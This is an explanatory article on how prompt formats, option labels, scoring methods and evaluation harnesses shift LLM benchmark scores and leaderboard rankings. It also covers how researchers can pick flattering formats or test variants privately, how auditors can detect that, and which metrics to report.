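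Changing the punctuation at the end of an instruction had a smaller effect on average. Replacing a period with a colon raised Nous-Hermes from 4 to 65 percent on one instruction and lowered Alpaca-13B from 61 to 19 percent on another, but the researchers chose these examples because the changes were large. Across all such edits, the average change was at most 7 points for 15 of the 16 models and 19 points for Alpaca-13B.

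A benchmark's original instructions can also favor particular models. Alpaca-13B scored more than one standard deviation above its own average on seven of the ten LMENTRY tasks with the original instructions. For most tasks, the top three models under the original instruction differed from the top three under the metrics Mizrahi and colleagues propose, which combine results over many instructions.

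In 2025, an overlapping group, Habba, Arviv and colleagues, released a far larger collection of answers in *DOVE*. They combined six styles of option label, seven separators between options, six option orders, 13 instructions, and zero or five solved examples, which gives 6,552 prompts for each question. They ran OLMoE, Mistral-7B, and Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 7,800 questions, and published more than 250 million outputs.

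The paper reports that the ranking of the models varies with these choices, but doesn't include the rankings. It does show that different models do best with different formats. OLMoE did best with Greek letters as option labels, which were the third-best choice for Mistral. OLMoE's accuracy on HellaSwag, the sentence-completion benchmark, ranged from 1 to 99 percent. One of the option orders puts the correct answer first, so a strong bias toward one position could produce scores this extreme.

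Habba and colleagues found that including five solved examples in the prompt narrowed the range of scores, but the range still exceeded 20 points on every dataset they plotted. They also counted the questions that a model answered correctly with every prompt and those it answered incorrectly with every prompt. A 2026 study used a similar count to examine which questions determine the rankings on a leaderboard.

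### Twelve models in 26 configurations

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on the same 3,679 questions from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA. Each model answered every question in 26 configurations. Of these, 24 combined four templates with six option orders and used generation scoring, with replies of up to eight tokens. The other two used cloze templates, in which option order can't matter.

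The table shows which model won with each template, its score in percent and its lead over the second-best model.

| Labels | End of the prompt | Winner | Score | Lead in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. | Answer with the letter only: | Gemma 4 31B in all 6 orders | 87.3–88.6 | 158–206 |
| (A) | The correct option is | Gemma 4 31B in all 6 orders | 81.5–82.5 | 187–240 |
| 1. | Answer (1-4): | Qwen3-14B in all 6 orders | 60.1–62.8 | 91–292 |
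| A) | Your choice: | Gemma 4 31B in 4 orders, Qwen3-14B in 2 | 74.2–75.4 | 7–27 |
| None (cloze) | Answer: | Llama-3.3-70B in 1 version, Mixtral-8x7B in 1 | 60.5–61.0 | 1 and 3 |

Parupudi uses the ranking from the first template, with the options in their original order, as the reference. The other rankings have an average Kendall correlation of 0.42 with it, so a typical configuration reverses about 19 of the 66 pairs of models. The lowest correlation is −0.09.

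Four models therefore come first in at least one configuration, but Llama-3.3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B do so by only one and three questions, respectively. Parupudi acknowledges that these two wins are coin flips. The leads with the "Your choice:" template are hardly more reliable, since 27 questions are 0.7 points, about one standard error by the rule of thumb given earlier. The count of winners gives tiny and large leads equal weight, as does Brittlebench's figure of 63 percent for changed rankings. Eighteen configurations have a clear winner, which is always Gemma 4 31B with the first two templates and always Qwen3-14B with digits.

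The study's strongest result comes from changing the option labels from letters to digits, which replaces Gemma 4 31B with Qwen3-14B at the top in all six option orders. With either type of label, the top model leads by at least 91 questions, or 2.5 points, in every order. In the original order, the change lowers Qwen3-14B's score from 79.9 to 62.7 percent. Gemma's score falls from 88.0 percent to at most 60.2 percent, since it ranks third or lower with digits.

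The two templates differ in more than their labels. One asks for "the letter only", and the other ends in "Answer (1-4):", which leaves a model freer to begin with a sentence. The harness marks a reply as wrong if its eight tokens contain no standalone digit from 1 to 4. Parupudi recorded how many replies had no readable answer but didn't report the numbers, so some of Gemma's loss may come from correct answers that the harness missed.

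The pattern for letters can fail in the opposite way. Because it ignores capitalization, it can count the word "a" in an unfinished sentence as option A. Someone reading a leaderboard would still see the reversal, but both problems affect what we can conclude about the models from it. If most of Gemma's loss came from unreadable replies, an LLM judge and a longer limit on replies would remove it.

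### Which choice costs the most

Parupudi also compared the effects of option order, template and scoring method. He or she varied each one while keeping the other two at their reference settings, and counted only the questions that a model answered correctly under every variant. The average score in the reference configuration is 75.2 percent.

| What varies | Configurations | Questions right in all of them |
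|---|---|---|
| Option order | 6 | 59.8% |
| Template | 4 | 39.6% |
| Scoring method | 3 | 31.4% |
| Everything | 26 | 10.8% |

Nine of the 12 models lose the most correct answers when the scoring method changes, even though it has the fewest variants and so gives them the fewest chances to fail. Evaluators who fix the option order but not the scoring method therefore control the smaller effect for most of the models.

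But the two likelihood configurations also hide the answer options, and some questions are hard to answer without seeing them. The drop to 31.4 percent therefore combines the effect of hiding the options with the effect of scoring by probability. Comparing the letters' probabilities after the reference prompt would isolate the effect of the scoring method. The cloze style changed Alzahrani and colleagues' ranking more than hybrid scoring did, although both compare the probabilities of full option texts. This suggests that hiding the options has a separate effect.

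### Do unstable questions decide the order?

Parupudi calls a question fragile for a model if the model gets it right in some configurations and wrong in others. On average, 85 percent of a model's correct answers in the reference configuration turn wrong in at least one other. A single bad configuration can account for much of this. Gemma 4 31B scores 88.0 percent in the reference configuration and 30.6 percent in its worst, so at least 65 percent of its correct reference answers turn wrong in that configuration alone.

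The study's main claim concerns neighbors on the leaderboard. It compares each pair only on the questions that are stable for both models, finds no real difference there, and concludes that fragile questions carry 95.7 percent of the gap. The order of the neighbors is then "manufactured" by the harness. These are the 11 pairs:

| Higher and lower model | Lead at the reference, in points | Configurations that reverse the order | Questions stable for both | Share of the lead from fragile questions |
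|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, Llama-3.3-70B | 4.8 | 8 | 75 | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma 4 26B | 0.6 | 10 | 101 | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3-30B | 0.3 | 17 | 90 | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, Gemma 4 12B | 2.2 | 10 | 142 | 98.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3-14B | 0.1 | 21 | 158 | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 10 | 151 | no lead |
| Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-4B | 5.2 | 1 | 72 | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma 4 E4B | 4.8 | 12 | 143 | 100% |
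| Gemma 4 E4B, Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8 | 8 | 193 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mixtral-8x7B | 1.3 | 19 | 336 | 100% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, Llama-3.2-3B | 8.2 | 0 | 230 | 100% |

Parupudi found that fragile questions account for 95.7 percent of the gap between paired models, almost exactly the share expected if every question contributed equally. Only 72 to 336 of the 3,679 questions are stable for both models of a pair, so 91 to 98 percent count as fragile. The average for the ten pairs with a gap is 95.8 percent.

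That average gives a lot of weight to Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-14B, which are only three questions apart. When Parupudi pools all the gaps, the fragile share rises to 99.7 percent, more than would be expected from the number of questions. But a high share is likely because, by definition, a stable question can separate two models only if one gets it right all 26 times and the other gets it wrong all 26 times. Neighboring models rarely differ that much on any question, so both give right answers every time or both give wrong answers every time on most stable questions.

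In the last pair in the table, Mixtral-8x7B beats Llama-3.2-3B in all 26 configurations. The analysis still treats them as tied on stable questions and classifies their order as manufactured. It classifies the order of Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x7B the same way, and that order reverses in 19 configurations. The number of reversals is a much better guide to whether an order depends on the harness.

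A related warning about shortened benchmarks has somewhat more support. To save money, some evaluators keep only the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones. Parupudi finds a correlation of 0.28 between how well a question separates models and how fragile it is. Some of this correlation follows from the definitions, because a question that every model always gets right is never fragile and can't separate models. With the full set of questions, an average of four models come first in some configuration. The average rises to 5.1 with 100 random questions and 5.7 with the 100 most discriminating ones, so most of the increase comes from having fewer questions.

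### Which orders survive

Small leads reverse more often than large ones. In Parupudi's results, the five neighboring pairs less than 1.5 points apart reverse in an average of 15 of the 26 configurations, while the six pairs with larger gaps reverse in an average of 6.5. Some of the reversals in the close pairs are chance, since 1.5 points is about two standard errors. For three of the close pairs, most other configurations reverse the reference ranking.

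A lead of about 5 points can disappear when the format changes. Qwen3-32B keeps its lead over Qwen3-4B in all but one configuration, while Qwen3-4B loses a slightly smaller lead over Gemma 4 E4B in 12. The only adjacent models in the ranking that never change places are 8.2 points apart. Yi-34B had a similar lead in the experiment by Alzahrani and colleagues and stayed ahead under every change that didn't move all the correct answers to one letter, though its lead shrank to 0.6 points in the cloze style.

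Even a large lead can disappear when the prompt leaves out the answer options. Gemma 4 31B leads Mixtral-8x7B by 25 points in the reference configuration, but falls to ninth and tenth place in the two cloze configurations, where Mixtral is first or second. Mixtral's exact place is less certain than Gemma's fall, because Mixtral no longer comes first in any configuration when the TruthfulQA questions are removed. Removing them hardly changes the average correlation with the reference ranking.

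All these rankings cover open models, mostly small or old ones, on tests with short answers. They are weak evidence of how often formatting would reorder the best commercial models of late 2026. Two of those models did switch order in November 2026, but that involved a larger change to the setup.

### Two setups for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The non-profit ARC Prize runs it in two setups. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other setup, the Provider Adapter, uses features that each developer designed for its own models. It can preserve a model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense a long history so that the model can reuse earlier work.

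In two reviews from November 2026, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports scores on the standard setup of 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72 percent for Fable and 100 percent for GPT-6.2. The page doesn't label the setup, but Fable's score is so far above 79 percent that it presumably comes from the adapter. If so, Fable leads by almost 9 points on the standard setup and trails by about 2 with the adapter. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the smaller lead could be chance.

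GPT-6 Astra, the previous version of OpenAI's model, scored much higher with the adapter than on the standard setup. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 17.5 to 62.7 percent on the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning the model could do. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every reasoning level and 99.9 percent at best. It also used about half as many tokens with the adapter on the games it solved in both setups.

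The same disagreement had come up over earlier models. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2 percent for the model, the highest at the time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in the official setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 when the software kept the model's reasoning between steps and summarized old context. ARC Prize replied that it leaves such provider-specific settings out of its official scoring to keep comparisons fair.

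The adapter goes well beyond formatting because it changes what a model can remember from earlier in the game, whereas a separator or an option label changes how a question looks. The reversal between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 is therefore not evidence that punctuation or layout would reorder them. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because it considers them measures of different things. The standard setup compares models under the same conditions, and the adapter measures how well each model does with the tools its developer built.

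## Choosing a format to win, and how to detect it

Researchers who compare models usually choose the prompt format, and one of the models is often their own. By trying ten formats and publishing the best one, they can add several points to their model's score without writing anything false. Other researchers can later check whether the published format favors one model more than most formats do, but they can seldom find out why it was chosen.

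### Four ways to gain an advantage

| What the author does | How it can happen innocently |
|---|---|
| Picks a format that flatters their own model | They developed the model with that format and never tried another |
| Picks a format that hurts rivals | The harness couldn't read a rival's answers, and nobody looked at them |
| Tunes their own model's prompt and leaves rivals on the default | They spent months with one model and an afternoon with the others |
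| Trains their model on the benchmark's exact format | Public benchmark prompts ended up in the training data |

Searching for a format that hurts rival models is the hardest practice to excuse, because it only helps to win the comparison. Tuning a model's own prompt also helps the people who will use the model with that prompt.

Evaluation software can also favor a model through its default format. According to *Evaluation is All You Need*, some open-source harnesses put the correct answer to every GPQA Diamond question at A by default. The DeepSeek models tested there scored higher with the correct answer at A than at B, C or D. A developer who used such a harness and copied rivals' scores from other papers would gain an advantage without deliberately choosing the format. The paper's subtitle refers to "Strategic Overclaiming", but its experiments show only that the settings affect scores,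 not that developers chose them strategically.

### How much selection buys

Suppose a model's scores in different formats follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives the expected gain from trying *k* settings and reporting the best:

$$\text{expected gain} = \sigma\cdot\mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_k)]$$

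where the *Z*s are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Formats tried | Standard deviations above average | Gain in points if σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 |

The first few tries bring most of the gain. A standard deviation of 3 points is realistic for the small open models that Seleznyov and colleagues tested with likelihood scoring, but the spread can be much smaller. In Messing's MMLU test, average accuracy under four sensible prompts ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 percent. That suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so choosing the best of ten such prompts would add about 1 point.

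Messing excluded a fifth prompt, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, because many of the replies to it were cut off. Marking those replies wrong would have raised the share of the error in the estimated score due to the prompt from 2.7 to 70 percent. Leaving one instruction out of a rival model's prompt can therefore lower its score far more than careful tuning raises the score of the author's own model.

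What matters for a ranking is the gap between two models. With ten formats and a standard deviation of 3 points for each model, an author can expect to shift the gap by these amounts:

| What the author chooses | Expected shift in points |
|---|---|
| The best format for their own model, a random one for the rival | 4.6 |
| One format for both, where format effects have a correlation of 0.5 | 4.6 |
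| One format for both, where format effects are independent | 6.5 |
| The best format for their own model, the worst for the rival | 9.2 |

The second and third rows follow from the standard deviation of the gap, which is 3√(2(1 − *r*)) when the format effects have correlation *r*. Giving every model the same format therefore doesn't rule out selection. In the delimiter experiment in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), picking the line break would have put Gemma-2-9B ahead of Qwen2.5-7B.

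Part of the gain is usually luck. Suppose the 3-point standard deviation combines a real format effect with a standard deviation of 2.4 points and chance variation with one of 1.8 (2.4² + 1.8² = 3²). The real effect then accounts for 64 percent of the variance, so on new questions in the same format the author would keep about 3.0 points of the 4.6-point gain.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the part of a winning prompt's score that is lost on new questions the winner's curse, and proposes a way to remove it. After searching for a good prompt, the evaluator freezes a shortlist and takes a new set of questions. The evaluator repeatedly splits these questions into two parts, using one to decide how much weight each prompt gets and the other to measure the score. In the paper's MMLU-Pro experiments with eleven open models, the winner's original score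 could be too high, and reporting it could change whether a tuned prompt seemed better than the default.

New questions expose only the luck, however. Finding out whether the format itself favors the author's model takes new formats.

### A simulated leaderboard for embedding models

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, which a search engine can use to find texts with a similar meaning. Many of these models accept a short instruction before the text, and MTEB, a widely used benchmark for them, lets contributors supply their own instructions. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) ran six open embedding models on 11 MTEB tasks with about 40 instructions per task. The instructions differ in wording, so the study covers more than formatting.

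bge-large ranked fifth when every model used its default instructions. It rose to third when it got its best instruction for each task and its rivals kept their defaults. Any of the six models could come first if it got its best instructions and its rivals got their worst, including bge-small, which ranked last with the defaults.

The rise to third is less secure than it sounds. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also redrew the tasks and instructions at random 1,000 times and averaged each model's rank:

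| Model | All on default | Own best, rivals on default | Own best, rivals on worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaLM | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| e5-large | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| bge-large | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| bge-base | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| bge-small | 5.6 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

By this measure, bge-large hardly moves in the ranking, and e5-large stays ahead of it. The two smaller BGE models gain a place or more. KaLM gains nothing, partly because its default instruction was already its best on six of the 11 tasks.

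Choosing bad instructions for rival models has a much larger effect than tuning the instructions for one's own. MTEB contributors can't do this because they set only their own instructions, but a researcher who runs every model for a paper can. The worst instructions would be hard to hide, though. With them, bge-small's score on one task, searching for arguments about controversial questions, fell from 0.576 to 0.009, and most readers would suspect a fault if they saw a score that low.

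A default prompt can also put a model at a disadvantage. The BGE models use "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:" on every task, even classifying tweets by sentiment, where bge-base scored 0.417 with this default and 0.518 with "Label this example:". Comparing a carefully prompted new model with bge-base on its default would give the new model a lead of about 10 points on this task from the prompt alone.

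### Weak baselines in reinforcement learning

The neglected baseline can be an earlier version of the author's own model. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers. Some of the papers had reported large gains in mathematics even from random rewards. Most of the seven listed a score for the model before this training that was well below its score in the developer's report or in standardized tests. In several, the model scored lower after the training than it had in the standardized tests before it.

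*Spurious Rewards* reported that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 21.4 points, from about 49 percent. The same starting model had scored 64.3 percent with a simple prompt in the standardized evaluation from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). From that baseline, the gain would be about 6 points. Liu and colleagues got 69.0 percent from the starting model by leaving out the chat template, which would reduce the gain to about 1 point.

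These subtractions mix different test setups, as a commenter pointed out under the forum version of the analysis, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. A better setup might also add 15 points to the trained model's score, leaving the gain as large as before. To settle this, someone would have to run both versions of the model in the same setup, but Chandak and colleagues replied that, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. The commenter concluded that the papers give too little evidence for confidence in their claims, which seems right and is a weaker conclusion than saying the gains are false.

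It is also unclear how much of the 15 points comes from formatting. Chandak and colleagues list several likely faults, including wrong formats, poor answer extraction, unsuitable sampling temperatures, short output limits and missing examples, and they call these problems accidental. Their main argument still holds despite the commenter's objection. If better settings alone can produce a similar gain, the gain is poor evidence that training improved the model's reasoning.

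### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective reporting involves model variants, not formats. On Chatbot Arena, visitors write their own prompts and vote for the better of two anonymous answers, so developers can't choose the format. But Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few developers privately test several unreleased variants and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before releasing Llama 4.

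The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained. To measure the effect of chance, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069 on the site's rating scale, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could easily be luck, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that luck. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

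Their estimate of the typical gain is less reliable. The paper's summary of its simulation gives about 100 points for ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Formats matter more when a language model replaces the voters, because the judge's prompt becomes another setting to choose. Messing estimated the expected gain from 27 tries under three kinds of judging, in rating points:

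| Who judges | In the sample of 4,676 comparisons | With 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One language model with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Average of three language models and five prompts | 32 | 7 |

More votes reduce the luck, but with a single judge and prompt they leave most of the gain in place.

Picking the best of 27 variants of one model usually inflates the score less than picking the best of 27 independent tries, because the variants tend to get the same questions right. The same should hold for 27 formats of one prompt. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how large a lead must be to count as evidence after an undisclosed search for the best variant. Without a search, a lead of 1.64 standard errors is enough at the 5 percent level. After 27 tries, the lead must be about 2.9 standard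 errors if the auditor assumes nothing about how similar the variants are. Across a range of plausible similarities, 27 model variants required the same lead as 5 to 19 independent tries.

Yang and Chen then checked 394 pairs of neighboring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead failed even the test that ignores selection. Chance could therefore have decided the order of nearly all neighbors, so an author wouldn't need a search to come out ahead.

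### Rerunning the comparison in fresh formats

An auditor can test for format selection by rerunning all the models in formats that the author did not choose. The auditor should fix a rule for generating these formats, such as the grammar of Sclar and colleagues, before seeing any scores. Suppose the auditor draws 19 formats, and the author's model has a larger lead in the published format than in any of them. If the published format had also been drawn at random, this would happen 1 time in 20.

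Looking at each model separately shows where the lead came from:

| What the author did | Author's model in the published format | Rivals in their published formats |
|---|---|---|
| Picked a flattering format | Near the top of its range | Anywhere |
| Picked a format that hurts rivals | Anywhere | Near the bottom of their ranges |
| Tuned only their own prompt | Near the top of its range | Wherever the default falls |
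| Trained on the benchmark's format | Near the top of its range | Anywhere |

The author's model looks similar in three of the four rows. If it leads because it was tuned more than the others, its lead would shrink if every model got the same number of tuning attempts. Checking whether it was trained on the format requires a separate test.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen used this approach to find where each embedding model's reported score fell among its scores with the other instructions. Most models' reported scores were above the median. They compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try several analyses and report the one that gives a favorable result, and note that it can be unintentional.

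A developer's default instruction may also score well without having been selected for its score. The developer may have trained the model with it, or may write better instructions than a language model does. Some of the generated instructions are clumsy, such as "Text pair similarity assessment (SemEval STS 2014, eng):", so a default that scores above the median of the generated set is only weak evidence that anyone searched for a high-scoring instruction.

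### How strong is a 1-in-1,000 result?

Suppose a paper compares the author's model with two rivals, and an auditor runs all three in ten formats, including the published one. The published format turns out to be the best of the ten for the author's model and the worst for both rivals. If formats affect the three models independently, a random format has a 1 in 10 chance of each result, so the probability of all three is

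$$\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{1000}$$

The choice of this format makes it more likely, but not almost certain, that the author searched for it. One of the ten formats in this set has all three properties. An author who searched all ten for the largest lead would certainly have picked it, and an author who chose at random would have picked it 1 time in 10, so the choice multiplies the odds of a search by ten. Only 1 in 100 sets of ten contains such a format, but this does not raise the multiplier to a thousand, because it limits authors who search as much as those who choose at random. If 5 percent of authors search in this way and the rest choose at random, the probability that this author searched rises from 5 to about 34 percent.

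Formats may well affect the two rivals similarly, especially if they come from the same family. If the rivals always did worst in the same format, the probability of the whole pattern would be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. The factor of ten would stay the same, because it depends only on how many formats the author could have chosen from.

Stronger evidence requires more choices. If the author picked a separate format for each of three benchmarks, and each was the most favorable of ten, the odds that the formats were chosen to win would rise by a factor of 1,000. An auditor who searches hundreds of papers for suspicious patterns should also expect to find a few by chance.

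### Testing for memorized wording, order or format

In *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models depend on a benchmark's exact text. They had a language model rephrase every MMLU question, left the answer options and instructions unchanged, and used McNemar's test to compare each model's right and wrong answers on the two versions. In the preprint, 20 of 26 models did significantly worse on the rephrased questions and none did significantly better. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the models.

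| Model | Original | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.0 | 76.8 |
| Gemma 27B | 73.2 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| Falcon 7B | 26.5 | 26.4 |

In the final version of their paper, Cohen-Inger and colleagues tested 32 models and found an average relative drop of 2.75 percent on MMLU. They interpret the drops as overfitting and find it troubling that the most accurate models tend to lose the most. But the accuracy of a model like Falcon 7B, which scores about as well as guessing, can hardly fall further.

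The rephrasing may also have made some questions harder. In one law question, the options originally completed the sentence "he will most likely be found…". The new version asks for "the most probable outcome", which fits the same options less well. Rephrasing newly written questions in the same way would show how large a drop to expect without any memorization.

Despite the drops, the five most accurate models in the preprint keep their order after rephrasing. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) also compares original questions with paraphrases. It combines the results of many models to identify which questions they had probably seen, and finds that the inflated scores rarely change the ranking.

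Another test checks whether a model has memorized the order of the answer options. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) compared eight models' accuracy on image questions with the options in the dataset's original order and in three random orders. Only GPT-6 Luna stood out, scoring 1.1 to 1.5 percent higher with the original order in all four comparisons. It may have seen that order in training, but its strong position bias could produce the same result.

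A fairer comparison would keep the correct answer in place and rearrange only the wrong ones. With four options, this gives five alternatives to the original order. A model that still does better with the original order has probably memorized it, unless that order is helpful, as it may be in MMLU.

These experiments changed only the wording or the order. To test whether a model was trained on the format itself, an auditor could run the benchmark's old questions and some newly written ones in both the usual format and several new formats. A model that has memorized the old questions should do unusually well on them, while a model that has learned only the format should lose more accuracy than other models on both sets of questions when the format changes.

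### Selection without proof of intent

When a format strongly favors an author's own model, this is evidence that the format was not chosen by chance. The author may have searched through ten formats for the largest lead, or may have kept fixing the prompt until their own model's answers were readable and then run the rivals once. Both produce the same scores and the same effect on the ranking, so an auditor can reject the comparison without accusing anyone.

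Preregistration would rule out some of these explanations. If the author publishes the format before running any model, the scores can't have influenced the choice. Preregistration doesn't help if the author had already run the models privately or had trained their own model on that format.

A complete run log would show how many formats the author tried on each model, in what order and with what results. Suppose the log lists 12 formats for the author's model and one for each rival. If scores vary across formats with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 12 is expected to exceed the average by 4.9 points, so a published lead of 4 points would be no evidence that the author's model is better. Yang and Chen had no such logs for the leaderboard entries they audited, so they could only calculate how many hidden tries it would take to account for each lead.

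Logs can be better evidence of intent than scores. If an author stopped trying formats as soon as their model took the lead, or dropped the formats in which a rival did well, the order of the runs would show it. Authors can leave runs out of their own logs, so a log from whoever hosts the models or the leaderboard would be more convincing.

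## Reporting scores across formats

Testing two models in ten formats produces twenty scores, but a leaderboard shows only one per model. There are four common ways to choose what to publish, and each measures something different.

| What to publish | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The score in one format, fixed for everyone | Which model does better on exactly this test? | The format may suit some models more than others |
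| The average over many formats | Which model does better for someone who picks a reasonable format without testing it? | The result depends on which formats are in the set |
| Each model's best score | Which model does better after someone has tuned the prompt? | The score rises with the number of formats tried |
| Each model's worst score | Which model suffers least from a badly chosen format? | One broken format can decide the result |

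### How the metric can decide the winner

Mizrahi and colleagues turned some of these policies into formulas. They had different wordings of an instruction in mind, but the formulas work equally well for formats. If *s*<sub>f</sub> is a model's score in format *f*, from 0 to 1, and *F* is the number of formats, then

$$\text{MaxP}=\max_f s_f \qquad \text{AvgP}=\frac{1}{F}\sum_f s_f$$

$$\text{Sat}=1-(\text{MaxP}-\text{AvgP}) \qquad \text{CPS}=\text{Sat}\times\text{MaxP}$$

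MaxP is a model's best score across formats, and AvgP is its average score. Saturation (Sat) is high when the average is close to the best score, and CPS is a combined performance score. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend MaxP to developers who will use a model with one fixed template, and AvgP to companies presenting a new model. They suggest CPS for choosing a model to run a product with many different tasks.

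Here are three invented models in four formats, with all scores in percent:

| Model | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Format 4 | AvgP | MaxP | Worst | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 72 | 71 | 70 | 67 | **70** | 72 | **67** | 70.6 |
| L | 66 | 82 | 72 | 56 | 69 | **82** | 56 | **71.3** |
| M | **75** | 68 | 61 | 64 | 67 | 75 | 61 | 69.0 |

If format 1 is the official one, M ranks first. K has the highest average and the highest minimum score, and L ranks first on MaxP and CPS.

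L has the highest CPS even though CPS is supposed to reward consistency and L is the least consistent of the three models. This happens because, among models with the same average, CPS rises with the best score until MaxP reaches (1 + AvgP)/2, which is 0.85 for an average of 0.70. Below that point, the less consistent model gets the higher CPS. An evaluator who cares about consistency should publish the average and a low-end score separately.

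Real models' scores can differ even more between metrics. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 16 models on a rhyming task. Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest MaxP, 0.74, but their averages were only 0.17 and 0.15. Either model could have worked for a developer who searched for a good instruction, but someone who typed the first instruction that came to mind would probably have found both useless.

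Generating the variants takes little effort. About 10 to 16 percent of the instructions that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote for the study were faulty, but leaving them in barely changed the rankings on any of the three metrics (the average Kendall correlations were 0.95 or higher, excluding one task).

The best score is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because it depends partly on luck and evaluators often can't tell which prompt is best. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts on random subsets of two benchmarks. The prompts differed more in their instructions and reasoning cues than in format. With 200 MMLU questions per subset, the rankings for Qwen2.5-7B had an average Spearman correlation of 0.86, yet four different prompts ranked first across the five subsets. The order of the good prompts changed between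 subsets, although clearly bad prompts did badly every time.

A developer loses little by deploying the second-best of several nearly equal prompts. The instability matters more to a researcher who wants to say which format suits a model. Du and colleagues suggest ranking prompts by their average score minus its standard error, which penalizes prompts whose scores vary between subsets. In tests on subsets held out from the selection, this method chose a better prompt than the plain average did in six of 18 comparisons, a worse one in four and an equally good one in eight, so the benefit is unproven.

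### The case for one format

In 2024, anyone comparing Llama-2-13B with Llama-3-8B on ARC Challenge could find these published scores, which Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, collected:

| Source | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 59.4 | 60.2 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 model card | 67.6 | 78.6 | 11.0 |
| OLMES | 67.3 | 79.3 | 12.0 |

The leaderboard used the cloze style, and the other two showed lettered options. Each source is consistent, but comparing one model's score from the leaderboard with the other's from the model card would give a meaningless gap. OLMES, a standard from the Allen Institute for AI, is meant to prevent this by fixing every detail of the evaluation for ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

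Its prompts normally begin with "Question:" and end with "Answer:". They include five hand-picked examples, chosen so that the correct letters are balanced. Each option letter has a space in front to match the token in the answer, although this slightly lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried it. In the cloze style, OLMES also fixes how to correct for the length of each answer. For ARC Challenge, it ranks the answers by

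$$\ln\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})}{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{“Answer:”})}$$

which measures how much the question raises the probability of an answer that the model might have found likely anyway. Gu and colleagues compared four such corrections on 15 models and chose one per benchmark. The chosen one was usually within half a point of the best for each model.

OLMES lets evaluators test a model with or without lettered answer options. Small base models often can't handle the letters, so evaluators run every model both ways and keep the higher score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports scores this way. The method is a limited version of publishing each model's best format, because every model gets the same two tries and nobody gains from searching longer.

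Testing a model with one fixed format takes little compute, and other people can reproduce the result. Sclar and colleagues want evaluators to report a range of scores, but they remark that a single format is enough for someone building one system. If a company's support tool will always send the same template, the company does not need to know how the model performs with other separators.

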